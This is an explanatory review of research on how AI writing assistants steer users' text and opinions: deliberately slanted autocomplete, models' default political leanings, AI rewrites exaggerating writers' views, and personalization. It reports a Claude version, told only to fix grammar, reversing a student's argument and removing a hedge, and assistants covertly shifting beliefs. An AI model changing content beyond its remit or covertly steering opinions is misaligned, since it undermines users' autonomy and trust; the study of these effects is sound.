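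Text that people accepted from the assistant accounts for part of the difference, but apparently not all of it. Poddar and colleagues fitted a statistical model that took account of how many suggested words each person accepted. According to the model, someone who accepted none would still write about ten more words on hobbies with the hobby suggestions than with the work suggestions. Although this is an estimate rather than a direct comparison of people who accepted nothing, it suggests that reading about a topic can be enough to make people write about it.

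Suggestions can change what people write about themselves without leading them to write anything untrue. Most people have both a job and a few interests, and a short introduction has room for only some of them, so a writer may well mention whichever comes to mind first.

Suggestions seem to matter less when the writer already has a definite answer. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas. Similar proportions of Indians wrote about Christmas with and without suggestions: five of the 36 who saw them and three of the 24 who didn't see any. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity GPT-4o suggested. There were still hints of an influence. Sushi, a common first suggestion for favourite food, appeared in three essays by Indians who saw suggestions and in none by those who didn't. Indians with suggestions also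 chose an Indian public figure less often, 44% of the time compared with 54% for those without. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Positions and beliefs about social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of whether suggestions can change opinions. The researchers showed 1,506 people in the United States a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society, and asked them to reply in at least five sentences. About a third wrote without help. The others had inline suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the program requested a suggestion and displayed it letter by letter. The writer could accept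 it one word at a time.

The researchers found that one hidden instruction at the start wasn't enough, because GPT-3's suggestions switched to the other side if a participant argued firmly for it. They therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the intended side. In a check of the suggestions people saw, 86% of the complete sentences supported that side.

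Five hundred judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence participants had written. Among people without suggestions, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. People with positive suggestions were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with negative suggestions were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from logistic regression, which compares odds, so they probably don't mean that the percentages doubled. Doubling the odds would raise the share of positive sentences from 28% to about 44%, and the share of negative ones from 38% to about 55%. Waldron (2023) reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, but the judges rated single sentences.

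Haste seems to explain some of the effect, perhaps because paid participants accepted suggestions to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), slanted suggestions moved the average text by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The slower group had plenty of time to write five sentences of their own, but the suggestions still influenced what they wrote. Participants also typed most of their sentences themselves, accepting only 11.5% whole and completing about another 25% together with the assistant.

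To find out whether beliefs had changed too, Jakesch and colleagues later asked everyone whether social media is good for society. They waited until after the writing task had ended, and not immediately after it, so that the question's purpose would be less obvious. Of the people who had written without suggestions, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had seen positive suggestions. Negative suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts in opinion were about 0.2 standard deviations, while the shift in the texts was about 0.5. So the suggestions seem to have changed what people wrote more than what they believed, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

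Few participants thought the suggestions were unbalanced. The share was 10% among those who agreed with the assistant's side and 30% among those who disagreed. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, 34% of those who agreed and about 20% of those who disagreed said it had. The division into these groups is rough because the researchers asked about participants' prior opinions only after the task, and the suggestions had slightly influenced those answers too. The researchers had avoided asking before the task because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it.

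### Tests on more divisive subjects

Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic because people had mixed views on it and few held entrenched ones. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, then led two experiments on more contentious subjects, with Jakesch as a co-author. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

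In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third had no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before starting. Everyone then answered a survey about testing, with unrelated questions mixed in to disguise the study's purpose.

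On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than people who wrote alone. That is equivalent to almost half of them moving one step, for example from undecided to mildly in favour. Reading the list had a weaker effect than writing with the suggestions.

About 30% of the people offered suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This group was self-selected, which probably makes the result more convincing. In the social media experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing started out more sceptical of testing than average, and comparing them with the control group would understate how far their opinions moved.

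The second experiment dealt with this kind of problem by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote anything. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some subjects and conservative on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group didn't move. This extends the result to subjects many people hold firm views on, and to slants in both political directions.

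Most participants who received slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The researchers had expected a simple warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some people before writing that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinions, according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

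If people who know about the slant change their opinions as much as people who don't, ignorance can't be the main reason for the change. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations". If manipulation has to be hidden, that description doesn't fit the people who were warned, though their opinions shifted too. The warnings may have been too general. A writer who knows an assistant is biased still has to decide whether a given suggestion makes a fair point, and it may well do so. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared with each biased suggestion.

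### Why opinions might shift

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contained good arguments. Someone who had never thought about a particular benefit of standardized testing might read about it in a suggestion and reasonably change their mind. Little would be wrong with that, except that the suggestions left out arguments for the other side.

The comparison with the list suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because people who read the same arguments in advance had access to the same information but their opinions moved less. The comparison is imperfect, since people may skim a list, whereas a suggestion appears where they are already looking and often bears on the sentence they are writing. Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt this explanation: the slant appeared from the first sentence of people's replies and didn't build up as they read more. This is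 weaker evidence, since a single good argument can persuade somebody at once.

People may also persuade themselves by writing, and psychologists have several accounts of how this might work. In self-perception theory, people who are unsure what they think look to their own behaviour for clues, so someone who has just written three sentences in favour of testing concludes that they favour it. In cognitive dissonance theory, writing something that conflicts with one's opinion causes discomfort, which people can relieve by adjusting the opinion. According to a third account, biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still the easiest to recall when the writer answers the survey question.

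All three accounts could also apply to the people who accepted no suggestions, because these people still wrote an essay. If the suggestions influenced which points they made in their own words, as the topics did in the experiment by Poddar and colleagues, they too wrote a more one-sided text than they would have without the suggestions. Williams-Ceci believes, based on earlier psychological research, that the slant in people's writing contributed to the change in their opinions, but she says that her experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism.

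A suggestion can also interrupt a thought. Writers often pause to work out what to say next, and a phone or email program can fill that pause with a suggested sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that participants may have spent the time evaluating the suggested argument instead of developing their own. Interruption favors neither side, so it can't by itself explain why positive and negative suggestions moved people in opposite directions. But it could make a slanted suggestion more powerful by keeping writers from finishing their own counterarguments. Researchers could test this by showing the same slanted suggestions to two groups, one during pauses and the other only after they have completed a sentence.

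People may also have deferred to the assistant as an authority. Among those whose views it contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But the researchers found no sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with it.

The experiments rule out some other explanations. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups shouldn't have differed much in their opinions beforehand. Opposite slants had opposite effects, so the change wasn't just a result of writing with an assistant. Participants probably weren't trying to please the researchers either, because only about 14% of those in the social media experiment guessed that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

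Dasher could change opinions mainly through the act of writing, because its users can't see far enough ahead to read an argument. If the display influenced what they wrote, they could persuade themselves of a view by writing it.

### How far the results reach

All these shifts in opinion came from assistants that researchers had deliberately and strongly slanted. In the social media experiment, 86% of the complete suggestions took the intended side and another 8% were balanced, so at most 6% took the other side, a margin of at least 80 percentage points. That assistant raised the share of people who said social media is good for society by ten points. If the effect on beliefs is proportional to the slant, which nobody knows, an assistant with a margin of 20 points would raise that share by about 2.5 points. An experiment with 500 people in each group would probably miss an effect of this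 size, but it could still matter in a close referendum if most voters used the same assistant.

The sessions were also short. Participants in the social media experiment spent about six minutes on the whole task, and both teams measured opinions soon afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably temporary. The survey weeks before the second Williams-Ceci experiment recorded people's starting opinions, so it can't show how long any change lasted. With daily use, the effect could accumulate, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions. Finding out would require testing the same people again weeks or months later.

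### Assistants that nobody has slanted

Ordinary assistants also have political leanings, although researchers disagree about how strong they are. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight language models in role-played conversations on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of them averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, but its answers varied so much that this could have been due to chance.

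The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that most of the six leading models The Washington Post tested with political questions leaned clearly left. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the newspaper's method and reports that the models leaned only slightly left under fairer and more realistic conditions. Even the models that carefully presented both sides often showed some preference for centre-left views.

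These tests put questions to chatbots, but an assistant that helps someone write may behave differently. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested writing in *IssueBench*. They combined a thousand requests that people had really made, such as "write a blog about", with each of 212 political issues, and gave them to eight models that were current in late 2024. On 180 of the issues, more than half of the texts from GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, took the same stance. That stance was neutral on 69 issues and favoured one side on 111. Some of the 111 were subjects like domestic violence, on which hardly anyone wants balance, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. On 17 of the 20 issues for which the researchers had data on voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

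When the request named a side, however, GPT-4o-mini usually took it. It wrote positively on 167 of the 212 issues when asked to, and negatively on 197, though it often mentioned the opposing view. GPT-3's suggestions also followed participants who argued against its leaning, until the researchers added their second instruction. A model's own leaning therefore probably has the most influence on people who start writing without a position. If someone begins with "Fracking should be banned because", almost any assistant is likely to suggest reasons for a ban.

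An assistant that takes the writer's side can still exaggerate the writer's opinion. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of assistants without a planned slant. In it, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph for them, based on their rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their finished text. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

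More than 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. They rated the writers as more extreme in the AI versions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and as more confident, by 7.8 points, as well as more optimistic and less angry. The distortions were smaller, but still present, when the AI was given the writer's full paragraph. In a follow-up, a disclaimer that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme didn't lead people to edit more or to choose their own version more often.

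The comparison assumes that people's own paragraphs conveyed their opinions accurately. Someone with a strong view may express it weakly, and about half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better. Some of what Röttger and colleagues call distortion could therefore be a more accurate expression of people's opinions. This explanation is less plausible where AI made writers appear more extreme, since most writers said they didn't want it to have that effect.

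Abdulhai and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their experiment on whether money leads to happiness, the share of essays that stayed neutral was 69% higher among heavy users of a chat assistant than among people who wrote alone, though heavy users may have cared less about the question. The results could also differ because people used the assistants differently. In the UK study, the model always received the writer's position before it wrote. People who only ask a chat assistant for an essay leave the position to the model, which stays neutral by default on many contested questions.

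A language model asked only to correct grammar can also change an argument. Abdulhai and colleagues gave language models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for the cars. A version of Claude told to edit only the grammar wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason, and removed the "perhaps". The essay still concluded that America wasn't ready, so a student who checked only for that could easily miss both changes.

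None of these studies of ordinary assistants measured whether the writers' own beliefs changed, but the text can still change readers' beliefs. In another follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, nearly 8,000 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each one. The AI versions shifted their ratings 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed the impression the writer made, and there was no clear difference where it had changed that impression little.

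## Whether writers notice the influence

Most participants in the opinion experiments said that the assistant hadn't influenced them, although on average it had. They may still have noticed part of what happened, because there were four things to notice: that a suggestion appeared, that the suggestions leaned one way, that the suggestions changed their text, and that their opinion changed.

In a hypothetical case, a woman starts writing about how social media keeps her in touch with relatives abroad. When she pauses, an assistant suggests a sentence about addiction. She rejects it, but it reminds her of a nephew who is always on his phone, and she writes about him instead. By the end, she thinks social media does more harm than good.

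She noticed the suggestion, since she rejected it, but one suggestion isn't enough to show whether the assistant's suggestions lean one way. She could notice the change in her text only by comparing it with a post about relatives that she never wrote. Noticing the change in her opinion would require remembering what she thought beforehand, which she may never have put into words. If someone asks whether the assistant influenced her, she can honestly answer that she rejected its suggestion.

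### What the questionnaires show

In the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the assistant were more likely to notice its slant than those who agreed, but less likely to say it had affected their argument. Perhaps people spot a slant more easily when it goes against their views, then accept fewer suggestions and so are influenced less.

The evidence that people did not notice the slant in the suggestions is fairly good. The researchers had made the slant strong, so anyone who called the suggestions balanced was mistaken. This also applies to the later experiments on more divisive subjects, in which roughly three quarters of participants given slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. The wording may inflate that figure a little because it combines two questions, leaving no good answer for someone who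 found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided.

The evidence that people missed a change in themselves is weaker, because an average can't show who was wrong about themselves. The ten-point rise in the share of people who said social media is good for society could mean that one person in ten changed their answer and the other nine truthfully denied any effect on theirs.

### Nineteen writers watch their own sessions

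*Reactive Writers*, published in March 2026 with Jakesch and Naaman among its authors, looks at individuals more closely. Nineteen people in the US and UK wrote about whether social media is good for society, and slanted inline suggestions appeared when they paused for a second or two. Right afterwards, each watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who stopped it at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning to write. People could check their memories against the replay, though they could still have invented reasons afterwards.

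Suggestions often arrived before the writer had finished a thought. One participant, a trained writer, said "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", and began typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. Most of the others read each suggestion and asked themselves whether they agreed with it. They didn't need to agree strongly. One participant accepted sentences because nothing in them contradicted what the participant was going to say. Two said that after several sentences they had started pressing Tab before reading the whole suggestion.

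Participants then made the accepted text their own by shortening it, changing a few words or adding an experience. One deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. They meant to soften the claim, but they removed its only qualifier.

Two participants who disagreed with the assistant felt an urge to argue against its points, so even the suggestions they rejected influenced what they wrote about.

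The researchers call this "reactive writing". In the classic account of composition, writers search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. The researchers argue that suggestions change the writer's question from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?" Writers still draw on their own experience, but often to support a point that came from the assistant. Some participants said that judging a sentence took less effort than thinking of one.

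To see whether the pattern held more widely, the researchers reanalysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the earlier social media experiment, 462 of them without suggestions. On average, people with suggestions took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They had a suggestion on screen for about 110 seconds of a session lasting just over four minutes. The researchers calculated that people who wrote alone paused long enough for suggestions to have been on screen for only 72 seconds. They concluded that people with suggestions spent at least 37 extra seconds evaluating them.

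The timings fit the claim that judging suggestions displaces forming one's own ideas, but they can't prove it, because some people may have spent those seconds thinking for themselves without reading the suggestion on screen. The researchers also in places make the more cautious claim that reactive writing happens alongside ordinary composition.

The researchers also used the logs to trace how suggested ideas entered the texts, sorting suggestions and essays into twenty topics with the help of language models. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text written with it. When people had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it were about four times as high as when they had seen none, and the odds that they typed something about it themselves were 1.65 times as high. Each extra suggestion on a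 topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it, about two of which the writer had typed. People could therefore point to much of the affected text as their own work.

Some of this correlation must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because an assistant continues whatever the writer has started. Someone already writing about addiction will get more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and also shows an effect. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction than people who wrote alone, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections.

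According to the paper's summary, writers did not notice the influence, but the interviews are more mixed. One participant saw that the suggestions were consistently positive and decided not to use them. Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. A third had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". The last two were looking back at their sessions with an interviewer who asked where their ideas had come from, so they may not have noticed the influence while writing. Still, writers can apparently recognize some changes to their text when they have a record to look at.

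Writers may soon forget which ideas came from an AI unless they keep a record. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and write a sentence about each solution. People did each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they correctly identified the source of an idea 92% of the time if they had done both steps alone. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because they usually claimed the idea as their own. The test was demanding, with forty ideas to remember, and the chatbot was in a side panel instead of making inline suggestions. But the participants in *Reactive Writers* also put suggestions they liked into their own words.

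### Feeling in control while getting help

Interview participants felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One said the suggestions had not influenced them, since they had rejected some. Another noticed that they had moved away from their original neutral position, but was comfortable with this because they could have taken the text back.

In an older experiment, *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues tested how much help people can get before they start to feel less in control. The sense of agency is the experience of controlling your actions and, through them, what happens around you. Alan Blackwell, who later raised the worry about Dasher, was a co-author.

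The researchers used an illusion about time to measure people's sense of agency, or how much control they felt, instead of asking them about it. When people press a button deliberately and hear a beep shortly afterwards, they tend to perceive the delay as shorter than it was, whereas they tend to perceive it as longer when something else moves their finger. An underestimate of the delay therefore counts as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

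Twenty-four people moved a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen to whichever of two targets they liked. Clicking on the target caused a beep after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and they estimated the delay. In three of the four conditions, the software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. At the strongest level of pull, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

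| Help from the software | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −17 milliseconds |
| Mild | −16 milliseconds |
| Medium | +10 milliseconds |
| High | +5 milliseconds |

Mild help made practically no difference. Between mild and medium help, the estimates rose by 26 milliseconds, which the researchers interpret as a loss of agency. Increasing the help beyond medium had no significant effect. The researchers had expected agency to decline gradually and suggest there may be a tipping point, though they tested only four levels of help on 24 people, too few to locate it precisely.

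Comments in the main experiment suggest that participants were aware of the software's help at all three levels, although many people in the pilot tests had failed to notice the mild and medium levels. With mild help, participants apparently knew the software was assisting them but still felt as much in control as before. The same could be true of someone who accepts a few suggestions from a writing assistant, which would explain why a feeling of control is a poor measure of how much the assistant has contributed.

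This is only indirect evidence about writing. Participants had already chosen a target, and the software helped them reach it. A writing assistant can do that too, by finishing a word, but it can also suggest a different target, and the experiment couldn't detect that kind of change. It also measured how a single click felt, while an essay takes minutes to write.

The measure is disputed. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) cites studies that found a similar shortening of perceived time without any intended action. Bergström et al. (2022) write that it is unclear whether objective measures like this one and people's own reports relate to control in the same sense. So we can't assume that the participants who told an interviewer they felt in control would also have underestimated the delay before a beep.

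### Whether Dasher's display makes the influence noticeable

Dasher shows its predictions openly, so users might notice the predictions' influence more easily. The discussion below is based on Dasher's display, not on evidence about users.

Dasher users can't avoid noticing the predictions, because they write by steering into boxes sized by the predicted probability of each letter. An inline suggestion, by contrast, usually appears without its probability or any alternatives.

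It's hard to see which words Dasher's display favours. After "a", the height of the b box reflects the combined probability of "big", "bad", "book" and every other word that starts with b, so users can't compare "big" with "large" by comparing the b and l boxes. They would have to find the boxes for both words and compare their sizes, and the boxes for the least likely words are too small to see. Users also can't tell from the display whether a box is large because of the supplied text or because of their own habits.

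A change in the text would be harder still to detect. In the earlier example, a pull strength of 0.5 would lead a writer with no preference to choose "big" about 20 times in 30 instead of 15. But a writer whom the predictions didn't influence would still have about a 5% chance of choosing it at least 20 times. Even someone who kept count would have only modest evidence of steering, and only if they knew they would otherwise have split their choices evenly.

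Dasher users who already have an unlikely word in mind can feel the delay in writing it, but they will probably write it anyway. The display's influence is probably strongest when they haven't settled on a word, but they have less reason to notice it then because the display isn't delaying anything they wanted to write.

Knowing how Dasher works might not help much either, since warnings about biased suggestions didn't reduce the shift in opinions. But Dasher users see the sizes of the boxes at every step, while those participants got a single general warning. Researchers could test this by asking Dasher users to estimate how often they would have chosen each word on an ordinary keyboard, then comparing the estimates with what they write on one.

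### The freedom to edit

Writers who say they were in control may be right. They could have rejected or rewritten any sentence, and the text contains only what they were willing to keep.

Writers are right that they have some control, since they can reject any word an inline assistant suggests, and the interviews show people doing so. But they can only reject what is on the screen. The participant who accepted criticisms that "weren't wrong" could have deleted them, but to return to the original plan they would also have had to remember the benefits they had meant to write about.

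Even without an assistant, writers don't fully control which ideas occur to them. A headline or a conversation at lunch can set the direction of an essay, and we don't usually say that the essay is less the writer's own. The same goes for a suggestion that the writer considers and adopts. But the suggestion can still have an effect, so a writer can be in control and still write something different because of the assistant.

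People also edit less than the objection assumes. The UK writers studied by Röttger and colleagues were unusually well placed to notice changes, because they wrote their own paragraph before seeing the AI's version, but they edited fewer than a quarter of the AI versions. Those versions made their writing clearer and also made their political views seem more extreme. When the writers rated how acceptable various changes by AI would be on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 81 to making their writing clearer and 35 to making their political views seem more extreme.

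Writers may have missed the unwelcome changes, or accepted them in exchange for clearer prose. Röttger and colleagues consider ignorance an unlikely explanation because general warnings didn't change what people did. That evidence seems too weak, since someone can believe that AI tends to make opinions sound more extreme and still think that the paragraph in front of them is fine. A better test would be to tell writers how readers had rated that paragraph.

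Leaving a statement uncorrected isn't good evidence that someone already believed it, even when correcting it would be easy. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements, such as one about government surveillance of email. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements before participants read them aloud and explained their ratings. Participants could have said they had misread the question, and some did. But 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had just said. People with stronger views were more likely to object, but even for statements they had rated at the end of the scale, nearly a third of the reversals went uncorrected.

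Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found something similar with AI text. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choices. In some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they did not object to 91% of these swaps. However, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine who had never objected described the swap afterwards, so people may notice a swap without objecting to it.

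Both experiments show that people can sincerely defend a position they didn't hold a few minutes earlier. But the participants were deceived about an earlier answer, while a writer who accepts a suggestion can see exactly what it says, so the experiments don't show that writers fail to understand their own text.

### Telling endorsement from unnoticed influence

A writer can be influenced without noticing and still endorse the result. Someone might take a good argument from a suggestion, forget where it came from, and still be glad of it after learning the source. The participant who had left their neutral position and didn't mind may be an example. But the researchers revealed the assistant's slant only after the interview, so we don't know whether this participant would have felt the same once they knew.

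Asking writers whether they agree with their text isn't enough to tell whether the suggestions influenced them, because they might have agreed just as readily with a different text. "They weren't wrong" is as good a reason to accept true statements about the benefits of social media as it is to accept true statements about its harms.

An experiment could test whether writers endorse the influence of suggestions by asking people for their views and main arguments a few weeks before they write. It would then randomly assign them to receive positive suggestions, critical suggestions or none. Afterwards, everyone would see their earlier notes and both sets of suggestions, learn how the assistants were slanted, and revise their text without help. If the groups' texts became similar, the writers hadn't endorsed much of the difference the suggestions had made. If the texts stayed different, the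 writers might have endorsed the difference, or they might just have been reluctant to abandon what they had written. Asking them to write a new text from scratch a month later would help to distinguish these explanations.

The same experiment could measure whether writers notice the influence. Before the researchers revealed anything, each writer would estimate how their text would have differed without suggestions. Nobody can check one person's estimate, because that person never wrote the other version. But if the estimated differences averaged close to zero while the groups' texts clearly differed, the writers as a group would have underestimated the influence.

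## Whether an assistant that learns a writer's habits steers less or more

In most of the experiments described so far, everyone in a group wrote with the same assistant. Gmail and other programs now fit their suggestions to the user's earlier text, which could either weaken or strengthen their influence on what the user writes.

An assistant that learns a writer's habits could steer less, because its suggestions resemble what the writer would have written anyway. Accepting "Cheers" changes nothing for someone who always signs off that way. The assistant could also steer more, because people may look less closely at a sentence that sounds like them. A person who never writes "I would be delighted to attend" will probably stop at that suggestion, but might accept "yep, count me in" before deciding whether to go.

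An assistant that learns a writer's habits can differ from the writer less often and still steer more, because the writer may accept a larger share of the suggestions that do differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a generic assistant makes 100 suggestions and 60 differ from what the writer would have written. If the writer accepts a quarter of those 60, the assistant changes the text 15 times. A personalized assistant might make only 40 differing suggestions in 100, but if the writer accepts half of them, it changes the text 20 times.

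How much an assistant steers a writer also depends on what it personalizes. If it learns only style, the claims in its suggestions still come from the model everybody shares, so a sentence can match the writer's voice but make a point the writer would not have made.

### Pulled towards an average

In *Interacting with an Inferred World* (2015), Blackwell gave a reason to expect steering from systems that learn from data. Programmers used to write explicit rules for how a program responds to its user, whereas a machine-learning system follows a statistical model inferred from examples, often of other people's behaviour. Blackwell argued that users of such a system submit to a comparison with those people, and that the effect will often be "a regression toward the mean", in which the system adjusts whatever is distinctive about the user towards what its model predicts.

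He also argued that users can correct such a system only "at one remove". They have no rule to change, so they have to change the data and guess what the program will infer from it. His example was TiVo, a television recorder that predicted its owner's tastes. The Wall Street Journal printed advice for owners whose recorder had apparently classified them as gay. The company briefly released a test version of a "Teach TiVo" function for modifying the model, but eventually concentrated on improving its algorithms.

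Blackwell was writing about machine learning in general and had no measurements of people's writing. His argument about the mean is strongest when the model is trained on other people's writing. If it is trained only on the writer's own, the mean is an average of that writer's habits. Someone who is brisk with colleagues and gentle with a grieving friend might get suggestions for the friend that are a little too brisk. Those suggestions would still steer the writer, but they wouldn't make the writer sound like anyone else.

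Writers' control over personal models is also indirect. An assistant that has learned "Hi all" from two years of email may keep suggesting it after the writer has come to dislike it. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that gives users more direct control by letting them save the preferences they want it to reuse. In the interviews that led to the design, one person said they always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting and wished the program would remember. Sixteen people tested the assistant, and reusing saved preferences made them 42% faster. The researchers didn't examine whether it also reduced steering.

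### How closely the suggestions match

The case for less steering depends on how well an assistant can imitate a particular person. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) used software that identifies authors by their style. It identified the right author for 81.5% of blog posts by 50 people, but for 15% after a language model had rewritten the posts to be clearer and more professional. For the work emails of 20 people, its accuracy fell from 71% to 19%. When prompted to preserve the author's voice, the model kept more surface features, such as characteristic short sequences of letters and words, but still removed most of what the software had relied on.

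An assistant that could learn from years of someone's email might preserve their style better than the one tested, which had only the message it was rewriting. The main tests also used a small model, though two commercial models erased nearly as much of the writer's style when they rewrote the texts heavily. A friend may also recognize a writer when software can't. Still, the experiment suggests that telling an assistant to sound like the user isn't enough.

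Writers may also misjudge how well a text matches their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some alone and produced the others by editing an AI draft until it reflected their style. According to a program that measures similarity of style, editing moved the drafts towards each person's own writing, but left them closer to AI text than to what that person wrote unaided. The edited drafts also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the writer's own unaided texts. Yet participants considered them just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone.

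The participants did the personalizing themselves here, and their idea of their own style may reasonably be broader than what the program measures. But if text can feel like one's own while staying mostly in the model's style, a suggestion that sounds familiar may have changed the writing more than the writer thinks.

### What a writing sample changes

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested personalized style directly. They had 176 people write three professional texts of at least 200 words each: an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona presented as a style and tone coach. Suggestions appeared only when the writer asked for them, were at most one sentence long, and stayed grey until the writer accepted them.

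Half of the participants first provided a short writing sample. GPT-4o, which also wrote the suggestions, reduced the sample to five descriptions of the person's style, covering features such as tone, formality and sentence structure. The program added these descriptions to its instructions every time the writer asked for help. So the assistant did not learn the writer's phrases as Dasher does, and it learned nothing more during the session.

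The researchers measured ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own, by averaging answers to four questions on a seven-point scale. Ownership was about one point lower for the proposal than for the unaided email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Personalization raised ownership by 0.43 points, a little under half of the loss. About 30% of the text came from the assistant on average, and personalization raised that share by five percentage points. Personalization had no significant effect on how much people edited, and practically no effect on writing quality or on how demanding people found the task.

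Zhang and colleagues conclude that suggestions in a writer's own voice feel less like handing over authorship. That may be right, but only the personalized group had to supply a writing sample, and contributing something of their own could have made them feel more ownership whatever the suggestions were like. The examples of well-matched suggestions also leave some doubt about how personal the style was. One participant, whose sample was a personal statement for graduate school, got "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact", which would fit many cover letters as easily as the "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset" suggested to someone without personalization.

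The higher acceptance fits both predictions. People may have accepted more suggestions because these were closer to what they wanted to say, or because they checked them less. If the assistant's share of a text rises from 28% to 33%, each accepted word has to change the text about 15% less to keep the total steering the same. The researchers couldn't check this because they didn't know what each person would have written in the cover letter without help.

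### Personalizing the sources

*AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a different kind of personalization. Forty-six people read two newspaper articles on opposite sides of an issue such as vaping or assisted suicide, then wrote an argumentative essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. Everyone could highlight passages as they read. The assistant drew only on the highlighted passages for 24 of them and on the full articles for the other 22. Both groups knew how their assistant worked. Neither version imitated the writer's style.

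| | Full articles | Own highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| Share of suggested passages accepted | 31% | 49% |
| Share of the essay that was unaltered AI text | 71% | 92% |
| Number of edits | 1,847 | 588 |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.7 |

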